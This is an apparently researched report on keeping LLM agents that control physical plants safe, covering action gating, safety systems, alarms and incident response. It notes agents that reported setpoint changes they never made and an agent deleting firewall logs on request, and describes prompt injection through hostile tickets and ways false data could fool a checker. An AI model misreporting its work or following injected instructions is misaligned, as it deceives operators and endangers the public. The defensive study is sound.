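Several recent designs let a language model propose actions while ordinary software decides whether to carry them out. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) requires that the model never have authority to execute anything. *From Detection to Action* (2026) checks a model's recovery plans against interlocks, operating limits and a simulation, and uses a safe fallback if no plan passes. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed software to choose among ten approved ways of defending a network gateway, so a misled model cannot add a new one.

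Such checks become harder to write when the equipment is already outside its limits. In *SiLR* (September 2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues studied a simulated power grid with overloaded lines that needed several actions to recover. A language model proposed one action at a time. Software tried each action on a copy of the simulated grid and applied it to the original only if the calculated result was acceptable. Otherwise the model had to propose another action, with up to three proposals at each of eight steps.

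Let *S*(*s*) be the set of lines that are overloaded when the grid is in state *s*. The severity vector *σ*(*s*) has one number for each line, which gives the size of its overload and is zero if the line is within its limit. If an action would change the state from *s* to *s*′, the strict form of the rule admits it only if

*S*(*s*′) ⊆ *S*(*s*) and *σ*ᵢ(*s*′) ≤ *σ*ᵢ(*s*) for every line *i*

The first condition means that no new line becomes overloaded, and the second that no overload gets worse. In practice, SiLR tolerates small increases, because the available actions are too coarse to avoid them all:

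*σ*ᵢ(*s*′) ≤ max(1.05*σ*ᵢ(*s*), *σ*ᵢ(*s*) + 0.001)

An example from the paper shows what can go wrong with the simpler rule of admitting any action that lowers the sum of the severities.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity before the action | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Severity after the action | 19 | 0.1 | 19.1 |
| Highest severity SiLR would admit | 10.5 | 10.5 | No limit on the total |

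The simpler rule allows the action because the total falls, even though the overload on line 1 nearly doubles. SiLR rejects it because the new overload on line 1, 19, is above the limit of 10.5.

A different score would not solve the problem. Suppose that only line 1 is overloaded in one state, with a severity of 20, while lines 1 and 2 each have a severity of 9 in another. Moving from the first state to the second overloads line 2, and moving back more than doubles the severity on line 1. Both moves should be rejected, but any single score rates one state as better or both as equal, so a rule that admits every move that does not worsen the score will admit at least one of them. Zhou and colleagues prove this for every possible score, including weighted totals and the severity of the worst line.

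The first test compared SiLR with other rules in three chosen situations, each repeated seven times. A wider test made the same comparison in 24 situations, each repeated five times.

| An action is admitted if | Episodes recovered, of 21 | Episodes recovered in the wider test, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| It passes SiLR's full rule | 21 | 120 |
| It overloads no new line | 20 | 113 |
| It raises total severity by no more than 5% | 9 | 96 |
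| The model proposes it (no gate) | 1 | Not given |
| It ends every overload at once | 0 | 0 |

The 5% allowance was the best of the four tried for the single-score rule. That rule often admitted an early action that lowered the total but left the model stuck with overloads it could not clear. From one such state, a conventional planning program found a way to full recovery, so the grid could still have been restored. SiLR rejected the early action, which made the model look for another. SiLR also did better in the wider test, but its lead over the single-score rule was much smaller, at 100% against 80%.

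Requiring full recovery at once failed every time because no single action was enough. The same problem could occur at the water plant. If a storm has lowered the chlorine to 1.0 mg/L and the rate limit allows the dose to rise by only 0.2 mg/L an hour, a rule that requires an immediate return to 1.5 mg/L would block every step towards it.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked the language model by planting instructions in its prompt, telling it that all readings were normal, or getting it to waste its turns. None of the 60 attack episodes succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. An attack counted as successful only if the grid ended up worse than with no intervention, or if the system reported a recovery that had not happened. Merely preventing the recovery did not count, although a line that stays overloaded can also do damage.

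In a separate test, 120 actions shifted the overload onto one line while keeping the set of overloaded lines and the total overload within acceptable limits. The single-score rule allowed 43 of them, the rule against new overloads allowed 11 and SiLR's full rule allowed none. The severity condition made little difference to recovery, so its main value is in blocking attacks like these.

Each check took 17.5 to 30 milliseconds on one processor core, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to respond. Such a check is therefore unlikely to be too slow for routine grid decisions.

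The 5% tolerance is a weakness because it applies to each step and can compound. After *t* steps, an overload could be about 1.05ᵗ times as severe as at the start. Eight steps would allow a 48% increase, and 15 steps would allow the severity to more than double. Also comparing each result with the starting severity would prevent this, much as comparing a dose with the last one a person approved prevents a gradual increase.

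A bigger limitation is that all these results come from simulation. The "real" grid was the same simulator as the copy, so every prediction was exactly right. A real grid would differ from its model, and the software calculates only the condition after the grid settles, so it could miss problems that occur before then. The checker also received true readings, because the attackers could falsify only the readings given to the language model. On a real grid, false data injection could make the checker start its copy from the wrong state, and it would then approve harmful actions even though its calculations were correct.

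### A separate safety system

A safety instrumented system combines sensors, a logic unit and devices such as valves to bring a process to a safe state when the process crosses a set threshold, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. It does not predict anything. Such systems are typical of refineries, chemical plants and nuclear plants, so many waterworks may not have one.

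In the invented water plant, for example, a second chlorine analyser feeds a separate controller, which shuts down dosing if the reading exceeds 2.5 mg/L. The maximum dose is 3.0 mg/L and the water uses up 0.6 mg/L, so the reading should never exceed 2.4 mg/L. A higher reading suggests that the other limits have failed or that something is wrong with the analyser, and either is a good reason to stop dosing.

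Stopping the dosing pump alone would not be safe, because the plant would keep supplying water without chlorine. The controller therefore also closes the outlet valve, and the town uses the water in its tower while staff look for the fault. The valve should be fail-safe, meaning it moves to the safe position when something breaks. A spring can close it whenever power or the control signal is lost, so cutting a cable shuts down the plant instead of disabling its protection. However, an ordinary power cut also stops the plant's supply.

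Some processes cannot stop safely and must keep running under simpler control. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant automatically returns to control without AI. The water plant could apply this when the agent stops sending valid messages as well as when it sends harmful commands. The PLC would switch to its simple dosing rule after two hours without a valid message.

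The safety system adds much less protection if it can fail together with the AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary controls would let through a dangerous dose once every ten years and that the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If the failures are independent, people receive dangerous water about once in 1,000 years:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year

Now suppose that half of the dangerous doses come from intruders who can also switch off the safety system. The rate becomes

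0.05 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.05 times a year

That is about once every 20 years, and a more reliable safety controller would hardly improve it.

This is why the safety system should share neither networks nor credentials with the AI. If one engineering password works on both, an intruder who finds it on the agent's computer can raise the shutdown threshold before raising the dose. OT Security Notes' *Safety Systems* (2026) extends the separation to hardware, software and the staff who maintain the two systems. Shared software is a risk because identical copies have identical faults. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where such faults were the main way several digital controls failed together and differently designed equipment is the established defence. The water plant's second analyser should therefore come from another manufacturer, and staff should calibrate the two analysers with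 different test solutions.

Complete separation also has drawbacks. NIST notes that some modern plants connect their safety and control systems so that operators can see both in one place. ISA's *The Impact of Safety Instrumented System Isolation* reports a move back towards partial or full isolation, partly because of regulation, and warns that this causes design and integration problems. A one-way link could be a good compromise for the water plant. The agent and the operators could learn that the safety system had shut the valve, but neither could use the link to send commands to the safety system.

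### When limits are too strict

Strict limits can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. If the water plant never lets the chlorine dose exceed 2.3 mg/L and storm water uses up 1.1 mg/L, only 1.2 mg/L is left, however good the agent's judgement is. Joo and Kim observed a milder form of this problem. The permitted range of the air-temperature setpoint would have let the test chamber warm by about 1°C, but the limit on cumulative change allowed only about half of that. One run ended early because the agent kept requesting changes after reaching that limit.

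The Simplex architecture has a similar problem. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI's freedom depends on how closely engineers can calculate the region from which the simple controller can recover. If engineers can prove recovery from only a small part of that region, the monitor will often take over needlessly. The paper's method for mobile robots calculates different regions for different conditions while the system runs. The water plant could likewise use separate takeover levels for dry weather and storms, but an attacker must not be able to select the storm levels with a false report.

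Needless shutdowns also wear operators down. If they have to reopen the outlet valve every week, they have a strong incentive to bypass the safety system, which would remove its protection.

An attacker may also want the shutdown. Someone who makes the second analyser read 2.6 mg/L can cut off the town's water without touching the chlorine. The plant can guard against this with three analysers and a rule that closes the valve only when at least two read too high. If each has a 1% chance of giving a false high reading in a given month, independently of the others, the chance of a false shutdown falls from 1% with a single analyser to

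3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. The system also still works if one analyser is stuck at a normal reading. An attacker would have to falsify two analysers, either to force a shutdown or to hide an overdose, which is hard only if the two do not share a network or a password.

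## Preparing for an incident and recognising one

The water plant's fixed limits still permit a chlorine dose of 2.6 mg/L in dry weather, so staff have to notice for themselves that something has gone wrong. An incident response plan sets out the roles and steps for detecting, containing and recovering from an attack or failure.

### Why an ordinary response plan falls short

Ordinary incident response plans start from signs of a break-in, such as malware or a login from an unfamiliar place. The water plant may show none of these signs, because the command is valid and comes from the agent's own account, and an operator may even have approved it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) points out that an attacker may only have to ask an AI system in the right way to make it misbehave.

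The same wrong dose in the PLC's log could have at least four causes. A ticket may contain an injected instruction, the analyser may be reading too low, an intruder may have stolen the agent's credentials, or the model may have made a mistake. The plant needs its security staff for an injected instruction or stolen credentials, an instrument technician for a faulty analyser, and the AI's supplier for a model mistake. While staff work out the cause, 1,000 cubic metres of badly dosed water leave the plant every hour.

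Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that operators who mistake an attack for a fault respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable. Engineers made this mistake after the first Triton shutdown at Petro Rabigh.

### Three frameworks for incident response

NIST's general guide to incident response is SP 800-61 revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts NIST's approach to language models and agents. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its *AI-IRS (AI Incident Response System) Approach Book for AI Incident Response* in January 2026.

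| Framework | What it adds | Failures without an attacker | Physical processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Authority, priorities, evidence and supplier duties for any organisation | Outside its scope | An example of an attack that shuts down or destroys equipment |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Log fields, team roles and playbooks for AI | Included, such as model drift | Passing examples, such as a car's sensors and a curtain |
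| AI-IRS | Two measures of readiness, observability and controllability | Included, such as mislabelled training data | A warehouse scenario and a warning about agents linked to robots or control systems |

NIST's guide is most useful to a plant for its advice on who has authority to act. Nelson and colleagues want the policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and contracts to state what suppliers may do on the owner's behalf. They also recommend handling incidents in order of risk rather than order of arrival. But by monitoring the "physical environment" they mean watching for people entering secure areas and tampering with locks, so the waterworks could follow the guide exactly without monitoring its chlorine level.

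The Coalition for Secure AI's framework goes into much more detail about AI. Its six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, corrupted agent memories and document stores, and stolen cloud credentials, but none concerns machinery. The framework also applies only to language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and agents, so it would not cover the numerical controller that moves valves at ENEOS.

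In AI-IRS, observability is how well staff can see what the AI did and why, and controllability is how precisely they can limit the effects. The goal is to have both, and a plant with neither is in the worst position. If the water plant can switch off its agent but has no record of what the agent read, it is controllable but not observable. Staff can stop the wrong dose, but they cannot find the cause and may shut down far more than necessary. If they can see the agent following a hostile ticket but cannot stop it, the plant is observable but not controllable.

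The AI Safety Institute illustrates this with a fictional company whose planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods at night. The developer replies that the model is working normally, the provider says the command was unexpected, and nobody finds the cause. With better records and controls, the company would have blocked the shipment and kept its other operations running.

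AI-IRS is a concept, and the institute leaves the procedures to later guides. The institute prefers to stop as little of the AI as possible, which suits a business with many connected AI services better than a waterworks. The water plant's PLC can dose by a simple rule without the agent, so switching off the whole agent causes little disruption. The institute also proposes that another AI should judge the cause of an incident and choose the response. That AI would have to read the same hostile text, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in investigations.

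None of the three explains how a plant should combine a cyber investigation with the control of a physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC come closest, advising owners to add both attacks on the AI and failures of the AI to their response plans and functional safety procedures, but they leave the steps to the owner.

### What must exist beforehand

The following preparations draw on all four documents.

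| Preparation | At the water plant |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI components | The agent, its model and tools, any learned detectors, and the equipment that depends on them |
| Separate logged identity | An account that only the agent uses |
| Records of decisions | Inputs, outputs, model version and approvals |
| Known-good states | Verified copies of settings, PLC program, model and training data |
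| People who may switch the AI off | The operator on shift, without a manager's permission |
| Vendor contacts | A number that someone answers at night |
| Practised manual operation | Dosing by hand, on every shift |

An inventory may reveal AI that the plant's staff did not know about, because some suppliers now build AI into ordinary devices. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend requiring vendors to disclose where they have embedded AI and where they host the models. The inventory should also list whatever relies on the AI's output, so that staff know what else to check when the output is wrong.

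The records need the most care, because staff cannot recreate them afterwards. A language model may give a different answer to the same input, so running it again may not reproduce the mistake. For each hourly decision, the plant should save the standing instructions, the readings and tickets exactly as the model received them, the model's raw output and every tool call with its values. It should copy the ticket's text because someone may later edit the ticket. A common reference number should link these records to the approval gate's record and to the command that reached the PLC. An hourly agent makes only 8,760 decisions a year, so storage should not be a problem. Without such records, a wrong action can go unnoticed for a long time, as Claude's false police tip did for more than two months.

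The agent's own account of events is no substitute for logs, since the agents that Joo and Kim tested reported setpoint changes they had never made. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly copying logs to a few log servers. If the agent has no access to those servers, it cannot erase the evidence when hijacked, and staff can stop it at once without losing the logs. The plant must also restrict who can read the logs, as with the historian's records.

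A known-good state is useful only if staff can tell whether the plant is still in it. They can store a cryptographic hash of the PLC program and of any model they hold themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Staff cannot do this for a model that the supplier runs remotely and may replace overnight, so they should ask the supplier to keep old versions available and announce changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without constant internet access, and want vendors to report any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

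Rules on who may stop the AI have to work with the staff on duty at night. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and has an AI engineer do it. A small waterworks at three in the morning has neither, only a single operator. That operator needs written permission to stop the AI, a working switch and some assurance that they will not be punished for a mistaken shutdown.

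Manual operation has the best record of any of these preparations. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) collects 30 publicly known cyberattacks on water and wastewater facilities over 11 years. None contaminated the water supply, which the paper attributes largely to operators switching to manual control. Operators did this at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, after attackers disabled a PLC that regulated water pressure.

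This evidence is encouraging but limited. Many of the attackers may never have tried to contaminate anything, and the evidence excludes attacks that nobody noticed or published. The operators also knew how to run their plants, a skill they might lose after several years with an AI in charge. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an invented incident every quarter and separately practising technical tasks. For the water plant, one of those tasks should be to switch off the agent without warning and hold 1.5 mg/L by hand.

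### An alarm that adds up small deviations

A simple alarm compares each reading with a fixed threshold, so it misses an error that stays just below the threshold. Engineers can catch such errors with a running total, often called a CUSUM (cumulative sum).

Suppose the water plant compares its main analyser with the separate one in its safety system once an hour. Let *x*ₜ be how far the main analyser reads below the other at reading *t*, in units of 0.05 mg/L. The total starts at zero, and after each reading it becomes

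*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The alarm sounds when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* keeps small, ordinary differences from adding up. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. A second total can track errors in the other direction.

With *k* = 0.5, a steady deviation of 1 adds 0.5 to the total at each reading. The total equals *h* = 3 at the sixth reading and first exceeds it at the seventh, when it reaches 3.5.

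| Steady deviation | In mg/L | Added per reading | Alarm if *h* = 3 | Alarm if *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 | Never | Never |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 7th reading | 11th reading |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 3rd reading | 4th reading |
| 4 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 1st reading | 2nd reading |

The regularly retrained detector missed the attacker who shifted the analyser by 0.05 mg/L a month, but this alarm would go off within seven hours of the first shift. An attacker who held the error at 0.025 mg/L would never trigger it, though an error that small would do no harm.

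These figures assume steady deviations, but real readings scatter. If the hourly differences vary independently and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, chance alone triggers the alarm about once every 120 readings, or five days, with *h* = 3. With *h* = 5, it does so about once every 930 readings, or 39 days. Scatter also helps detection a little. With *h* = 3, a deviation that averages 0.5 would trigger the alarm after about 17 readings on average.

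The documentation for the statistics software SAS describes choosing *h* and *k* from such averages, so that alarms are rare in normal operation but come quickly after a real shift. Another program, JMP, lets users start the total above zero, which speeds up detection of a problem present from the beginning. If the water plant started at 1.5 after reinstalling a repaired analyser, a deviation of 1 would trigger the alarm at the fourth reading instead of the seventh.

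Running totals can still be slow to detect a gradual change. Mattos and colleagues simulated attacks on fluoride dosing, using a model based on data from a Malaysian treatment plant. They set *k* to 0.3 standard deviations of the normal readings and the threshold just above the highest total seen without an attack. In their main example, the running total raised the alarm much later than a detector that looks for changes in the signal's pattern over time. It also needed a new *k* at each noise level. Neither detector gave a false alarm, but the researchers chose the thresholds to guarantee that and used the same sequence of simulated noise throughout, so false alarms could still occur in a real plant.

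Every detection threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. In the simulations reported in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025), raising the threshold reduced false alarms but let more attacks through.

### Why most alarms may be false

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector may raise most of its alarms when there is no attack. If *a* is the share of hours with an attack, *d* the share of those hours that the detector flags and *f* the share of normal hours it flags by mistake, the chance that an alarm is real is

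*da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*))

Suppose the water plant is under attack for 10 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The running total has a false-alarm rate of roughly 1% with *h* = 3 and roughly 0.1% with *h* = 5.

| Detector | Attack hours flagged | Normal hours flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 1% false-alarm rate | 9 | 87.5 | 91% |
| Catches 100%, 1% false-alarm rate | 10 | 87.5 | 90% |
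| Catches 90%, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 9 | 8.75 | 49% |

When attacks are rare, cutting a detector's false-alarm rate greatly increases the share of its alarms that are real, while catching every attack hardly changes it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer networks and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance. A UT Austin lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, gives a less extreme example. If 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector judges 90% of all traffic correctly, about 92% of its alarms are false. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy is therefore little help in judging whether an alarm deserves attention.

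If operators find nothing wrong in nine out of ten alarms, they will probably stop investigating them. But an alarm that wasn't caused by an attack may still be worth investigating, since it can reveal a fault that needs repair, such as a drifting analyser.

A second, independent check helps more than a slightly better detector. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of attack hours with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the plant acts only when both raise an alarm. It then flags 8.1 of 10 attack hours and fewer than one normal hour, so about 10% of the alarms are false. This works only if the detectors do not share a sensor or a cause of error. Requiring both alarms also means that the plant misses 19% of attack hours instead of 10%.

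### Telling an attack from a fault or a model error

Staff can narrow down the cause by checking the analyser against a hand-held chlorine test, comparing the commands that reached the PLC with the agent's recorded outputs, and reading what the agent had received. If the dose may be dangerous, they should isolate the agent first.

| Hand-held test and analyser | Commands and the agent's outputs | The agent's inputs | Likeliest cause |
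|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Match | False reading, nothing else unusual | Sensor fault or falsified signal |
| Agree | A command has no matching output | Normal | Intruder using the agent's account |
| Agree | Match | Injected instruction or false report | Attack through text, or an honest mistake in a report |
| Agree | Match | Correct and complete | Model error |

The plant needs two sets of records, as the second row shows. An intruder with the agent's credentials can send a command that looks normal in the PLC's log, even though the model never generated it. If the plant logged only commands, this attack would look like a model error.

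When the hand-held test and the analyser disagree, staff need to investigate further. If the analyser's own display is right and the SCADA screen is wrong, the problem lies between them, perhaps in the wiring or in altered software. If the display is wrong too, staff should look for an unrecorded calibration change. To check a report they suspect is false, they can telephone the person named as its author. Learning that a contractor never wrote the ticket attributed to them is strong evidence of an attack.

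The causes can also overlap. An attacker may alter the analyser and write a false storm report, and a model may drift in the same week as an intrusion. A worn sensor does not rule out an intrusion, so staff should finish all three comparisons even when the first seems to explain the dose.

Some researchers are trying to automate the task of distinguishing faults from attacks. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) place one detector beside the controller and another beside the equipment. They prove that faults and falsified signals affect the two detectors differently, so comparing the detectors' results can show which has occurred. They tested the method in simulation. It would not recognise a hostile ticket, because such a ticket falsifies no signal.

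Ahsan and colleagues' software combines physical readings with computer logs to find the causes of incidents in systems that manage solar panels and batteries. It starts from the physical quantities named in an incident report and traces backwards through the control program to find where their values came from, and forwards to find which device commands they affected. It then compares the logged events along those paths with patterns typical of particular faults and attacks, which human analysts already do, but slowly. The method worked in case studies of false data, equipment faults and corrupted computer memory, but Ahsan and colleagues also describe a case in which it could identify the wrong cause. Five case studies are too few to estimate an error rate.

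The water plant's plan should set a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, after which staff treat an unexplained dose as an attack even if they aren't certain. If the cause turns out to be a faulty analyser, the plant will have run without its agent for a night while a security team checked the analyser. But if staff mistake an attack for a fault, an intruder may still have access when they put the agent back in charge.

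## Containing an attack, recovering and reporting it

Once staff at the water plant suspect an attack, they have to correct the dose before they know what went wrong. How much they switch off depends on which parts of the plant they still trust.

### Containment, from mildest to most severe

| Step | What it stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block the agent's write access | New commands from the agent | The last dose, and other routes to the PLC |
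| Revoke the agent's credentials | Anyone using a copy of its keys | Open sessions, and PLCs that never check who sent a command |
| Return to conventional control | The agent's influence on the dose | An altered PLC program or a false reading |
| Operate by hand | Commands from altered software | Human error, and a lot of work |
| Shut down to a safe state | Further bad water | A town living off its water tower |

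An operator can block a hijacked agent's write access in seconds if a gateway in front of the PLC can refuse the agent's commands. The agent can go on reading and logging, so investigators can watch what it tries to do next. But the PLC keeps the last dose it accepted, so the attacker's dose stays in effect if the operator does nothing else.

Staff should revoke credentials that someone else may be using. If several programs share a key, revoking it stops all of them. Staff must also close open sessions, since some systems check a key only when a session begins.

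Under conventional control, the PLC sets the dose by its own simple rule. Returning to this is enough if the agent was hijacked or its model is faulty. If staff also distrust the analyser, the rule has to be a fixed dose, because a PID controller would respond to any false reading.

If an intruder may have altered the PLC, an operator has to set the pump at its own control panel and test the water by hand. If staff cannot tell what dose the pump is delivering, they should close the outlet valve. The tower then has 12 hours of supply before taps and fire hydrants run dry.

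The Coalition for Secure AI lists milder software measures, including disabling tools, limiting request rates and going back to an earlier model. Disabling the dosing tool would work much like blocking write access. An earlier model would probably not help against a hostile ticket, because it would read the same ticket. Limiting requests would not help either, since a wrong dose takes only one command.

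Staff rarely know at the start how far an attack has spread, so it is safer to begin with a stronger step and relax it as evidence comes in. This may mean a night of unnecessary manual work, but a weaker step may leave an intruder in control. At the water plant, the drawbacks of conventional control are so small that there is hardly any reason to stop at the first two steps. They would be greater at ENEOS, where operators would have to go back to adjusting two valves about 96 times a day.

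### Why removing a controller can upset the process

An AI that controls a process often makes constant small corrections, which stop when someone switches it off. A valve may then stay where it was, move to its fail-safe position or jump to the position the older controller would set. At the Kawasaki refinery, this could happen to 13 valves at once.

The jump can come from the older controller's accumulated error. Suppose the water plant's backup is a PID rule that keeps calculating in the background while the agent runs the pump. Operators have lowered the agent's target to 1.4 mg/L, but nobody has changed the PLC's setpoint of 1.5. The background controller keeps adding up an error of 0.1 mg/L that it has no power to correct. If *K*ᵢ is 0.2 per hour, then after 20 hours its integral term has grown by

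0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4 mg/L

Switching to this controller would raise the dose by 0.4 mg/L for no good reason.

Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer. At the moment of switching, the software sets the integral term *I* to

*I* = *u*₀ − *K*ₚ*e*

where *u*₀ is the dose the pump is already delivering. If the reading is steady, the PID output is *K*ₚ*e* + *I*, which equals *u*₀. The new controller starts exactly where the old one stopped and moves gradually from there.

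During an attack, however, *u*₀ is the attacker's dose, 2.6 mg/L. A perfectly smooth handover would start there and might take hours to bring the dose down. The operator should instead go straight to the last known-good dose, 2.1 mg/L. A sudden drop in chlorine dosing does not damage anything, but a sudden change could damage a boiler or a distillation column. In those, the operator would have to move to the known-good value as fast as the equipment can tolerate.

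The water plant also has to allow for the 30 minutes that water takes to reach the analyser. During that time the analyser still measures water dosed during the attack, and a PID rule would respond to it. The PLC should therefore hold the dose at 2.1 mg/L until the reading settles before starting the PID rule. The gateway must refuse the agent's commands throughout the handover, or the agent may overwrite the dose at its next hourly run.

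### Saving evidence while the water flows

Switching off the agent's computer immediately can destroy evidence, because it erases the working memory, which may hold an intruder's running program and the addresses it was connected to. But if staff take ten minutes to copy that memory first, about 170 cubic metres of badly dosed water will leave the plant.

Blocking the agent's computer at the gateway largely removes this conflict. Once the computer cannot reach the PLC, staff can disconnect it from the other networks, leave the power on and copy its memory without hurrying. They should not leave it online just to watch an intruder, who might start deleting files.

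If logs are not kept on separate servers, an agent may already have deleted evidence because someone asked it to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Loading the known-good program onto a PLC overwrites the altered one, which may be the only proof of what the intruder did. Staff can copy the altered program first, but the copy may miss code that exists only in the controller's memory, where the Triton malware hid. If they have a spare PLC that already holds the known-good program, they can swap it in and keep the old one for the investigators, for the price of one controller.

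The water is also evidence. Chlorine gradually disappears from a stored sample, so a test the next day would give too low a reading. Someone has to test the water on the spot and write down the time.

If staff still have to choose between correcting the dose and preserving evidence, they should correct the dose first, because a harmful dose can make people ill. Losing evidence can slow recovery, since staff who cannot find out what an intruder changed have to check or replace everything the intruder could have reached. If the operator on shift approved the harmful dose, a second person should handle the records, because that operator has a personal stake in what the records show.

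### Getting back to a known-good state

Recovery starts with the equipment, because correct settings are no use on a damaged machine. At the water plant, a technician can weigh the chlorine the pump uses in an hour. The pump should use 2.1 kilograms at a dose of 2.1 mg/L and the normal flow. The technician should also open and close the valves and recalibrate both analysers.

Engineers then compare the PLC program and every setting with the known-good copy. Besides the setpoint, an attacker may have changed the maximum dose, the rate limit, the alarm thresholds, the shutdown level in the safety system, or a valve's switch between automatic and manual. The engineers need a clean computer for the comparison, since the usual one may be compromised. Some differences will be innocent, such as a change an engineer made and forgot to record.

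The known-good copy has to be older than the intrusion. The Triton attackers were in the company's office network for months before anyone recognised the attack, so a recent backup would have been a poor choice unless it was carefully checked.

What else needs restoring depends on the cause.

| Cause | What to restore or replace | Is retraining needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction or false ticket | The agent's stored memory; the account that wrote the ticket | No |
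| Stolen credentials | All keys the intruder could reach; the agent's computer | Only if the intruder altered a model or its data |
| Falsified sensor | Sensor, wiring and calibration | Yes, for models trained on the false readings |
| Poisoned training data | Clean data and an earlier model | Yes |
| Model error | An earlier version, or tighter limits | Perhaps, by the supplier |

Prompt injection changes what a model reads but not the model, so reinstalling the same model achieves nothing. The agent's notes matter more, because they may still include a rule that contractors' storm warnings justify a higher dose. Searching the notes for the attacker's words may fail because the agent may have paraphrased them. It is safer to save a copy of the notes for the investigators and restore the version from before the agent first read the ticket, even though this loses some useful notes.

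Poisoned data can force a plant to roll back much further. In the earlier example, the analyser was shifted over ten months, so all ten monthly versions of the detector are suspect. The last clean model is almost a year old and may fit the present water badly. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends cleaning the data, retraining from a trusted baseline and testing the result before it goes live. If the water plant's second analyser stayed accurate, engineers could use its records to work out how far the first was off in each month and correct the ten months of data instead of throwing them away.

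### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers used stolen logins to open circuit breakers remotely at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting off about 225,000 customers. ICS-CERT's alert on the attack, published in February 2016, describes how the attackers also wiped computers, interfered with backup power supplies and corrupted the firmware of devices that carried commands to the substations. The distributors could no longer control those substations remotely.

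Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The control system took far longer to recover, and according to ICS-CERT, all three companies' operations were still constrained two months later. No AI was involved, but the case supports restoring service by hand first and rebuilding the computers afterwards.

Manual operation was possible in that case because the breakers had hand controls and there were enough crews who knew how to use them. A crew could restore a substation in one visit, since a breaker stays closed once someone has closed it. At the water plant, the chlorine dose has to change with the flow and the weather, so someone would need to dose and test on every shift until the PLC was trustworthy again.

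### The Israeli food producer, 2026

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to an Israeli food plant where the cold rooms were warming up, expecting a mechanical failure. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, they found that someone had changed the setpoints and safety limits, switched motorised valves to manual and fixed them open. The attacker had also locked them out by changing the central controller's login. The security company Profero, which handled the response, attributes the attack to an Iranian state-directed group. None of the accounts mentions AI in the plant's controls.

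The plant had two refrigeration systems, and the attacker damaged them to different degrees.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changed | Setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits | These, plus the record of which wire connects to which sensor, valve or compressor |
| Recovery of the controller | The same night | Days, tracing every wire in the electrical panel |

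Three compressors were also destroyed. Help Net Security reports that the replacements did not match the originals, so engineers had to rework the whole system and refill it with carbon dioxide. Production stopped for more than a week while the company waited for parts from abroad, according to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026). The accounts differ on whether the wiped configuration was part of the same case, as Help Net Security describes it as a separate one.

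A verified copy of the newer controller's complete configuration would probably have saved days of tracing wires. A known-good state must therefore include the wiring assignments as well as the setpoints. Neither a backup nor the containment steps could have saved the compressors, which were already damaged by the time anyone suspected an attack. The attacker could change both the setpoints and the protection thresholds, which were in the same controllers. A separate protective device that could stop the compressors regardless of the controller's commands might have prevented the loss.

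The changed login shows that an attacker can revoke the owner's credentials before the owner revokes the attacker's. A plant therefore needs a way to regain control without using the network, such as a physical switch on the panel and a sealed emergency password.

Hackers who have not yet been identified later carried out similar attacks elsewhere. KJZZ reports that on 12 October, attackers defrosted refrigerators at 150 to 200 Intermarché supermarkets and nearly 100 Coopérative U stores in France. A recovery plan that relies on calling a refrigeration engineer works much less well when about 250 other shops need one on the same day. Waterworks that share a supplier could face the same problem.

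### Bringing the AI back in stages

Before the water plant reconnects its agent, it has to close the route the attacker used, or another ticket could repeat the attack. Engineers can test the fix by giving an isolated copy of the agent the original ticket and many reworded versions.

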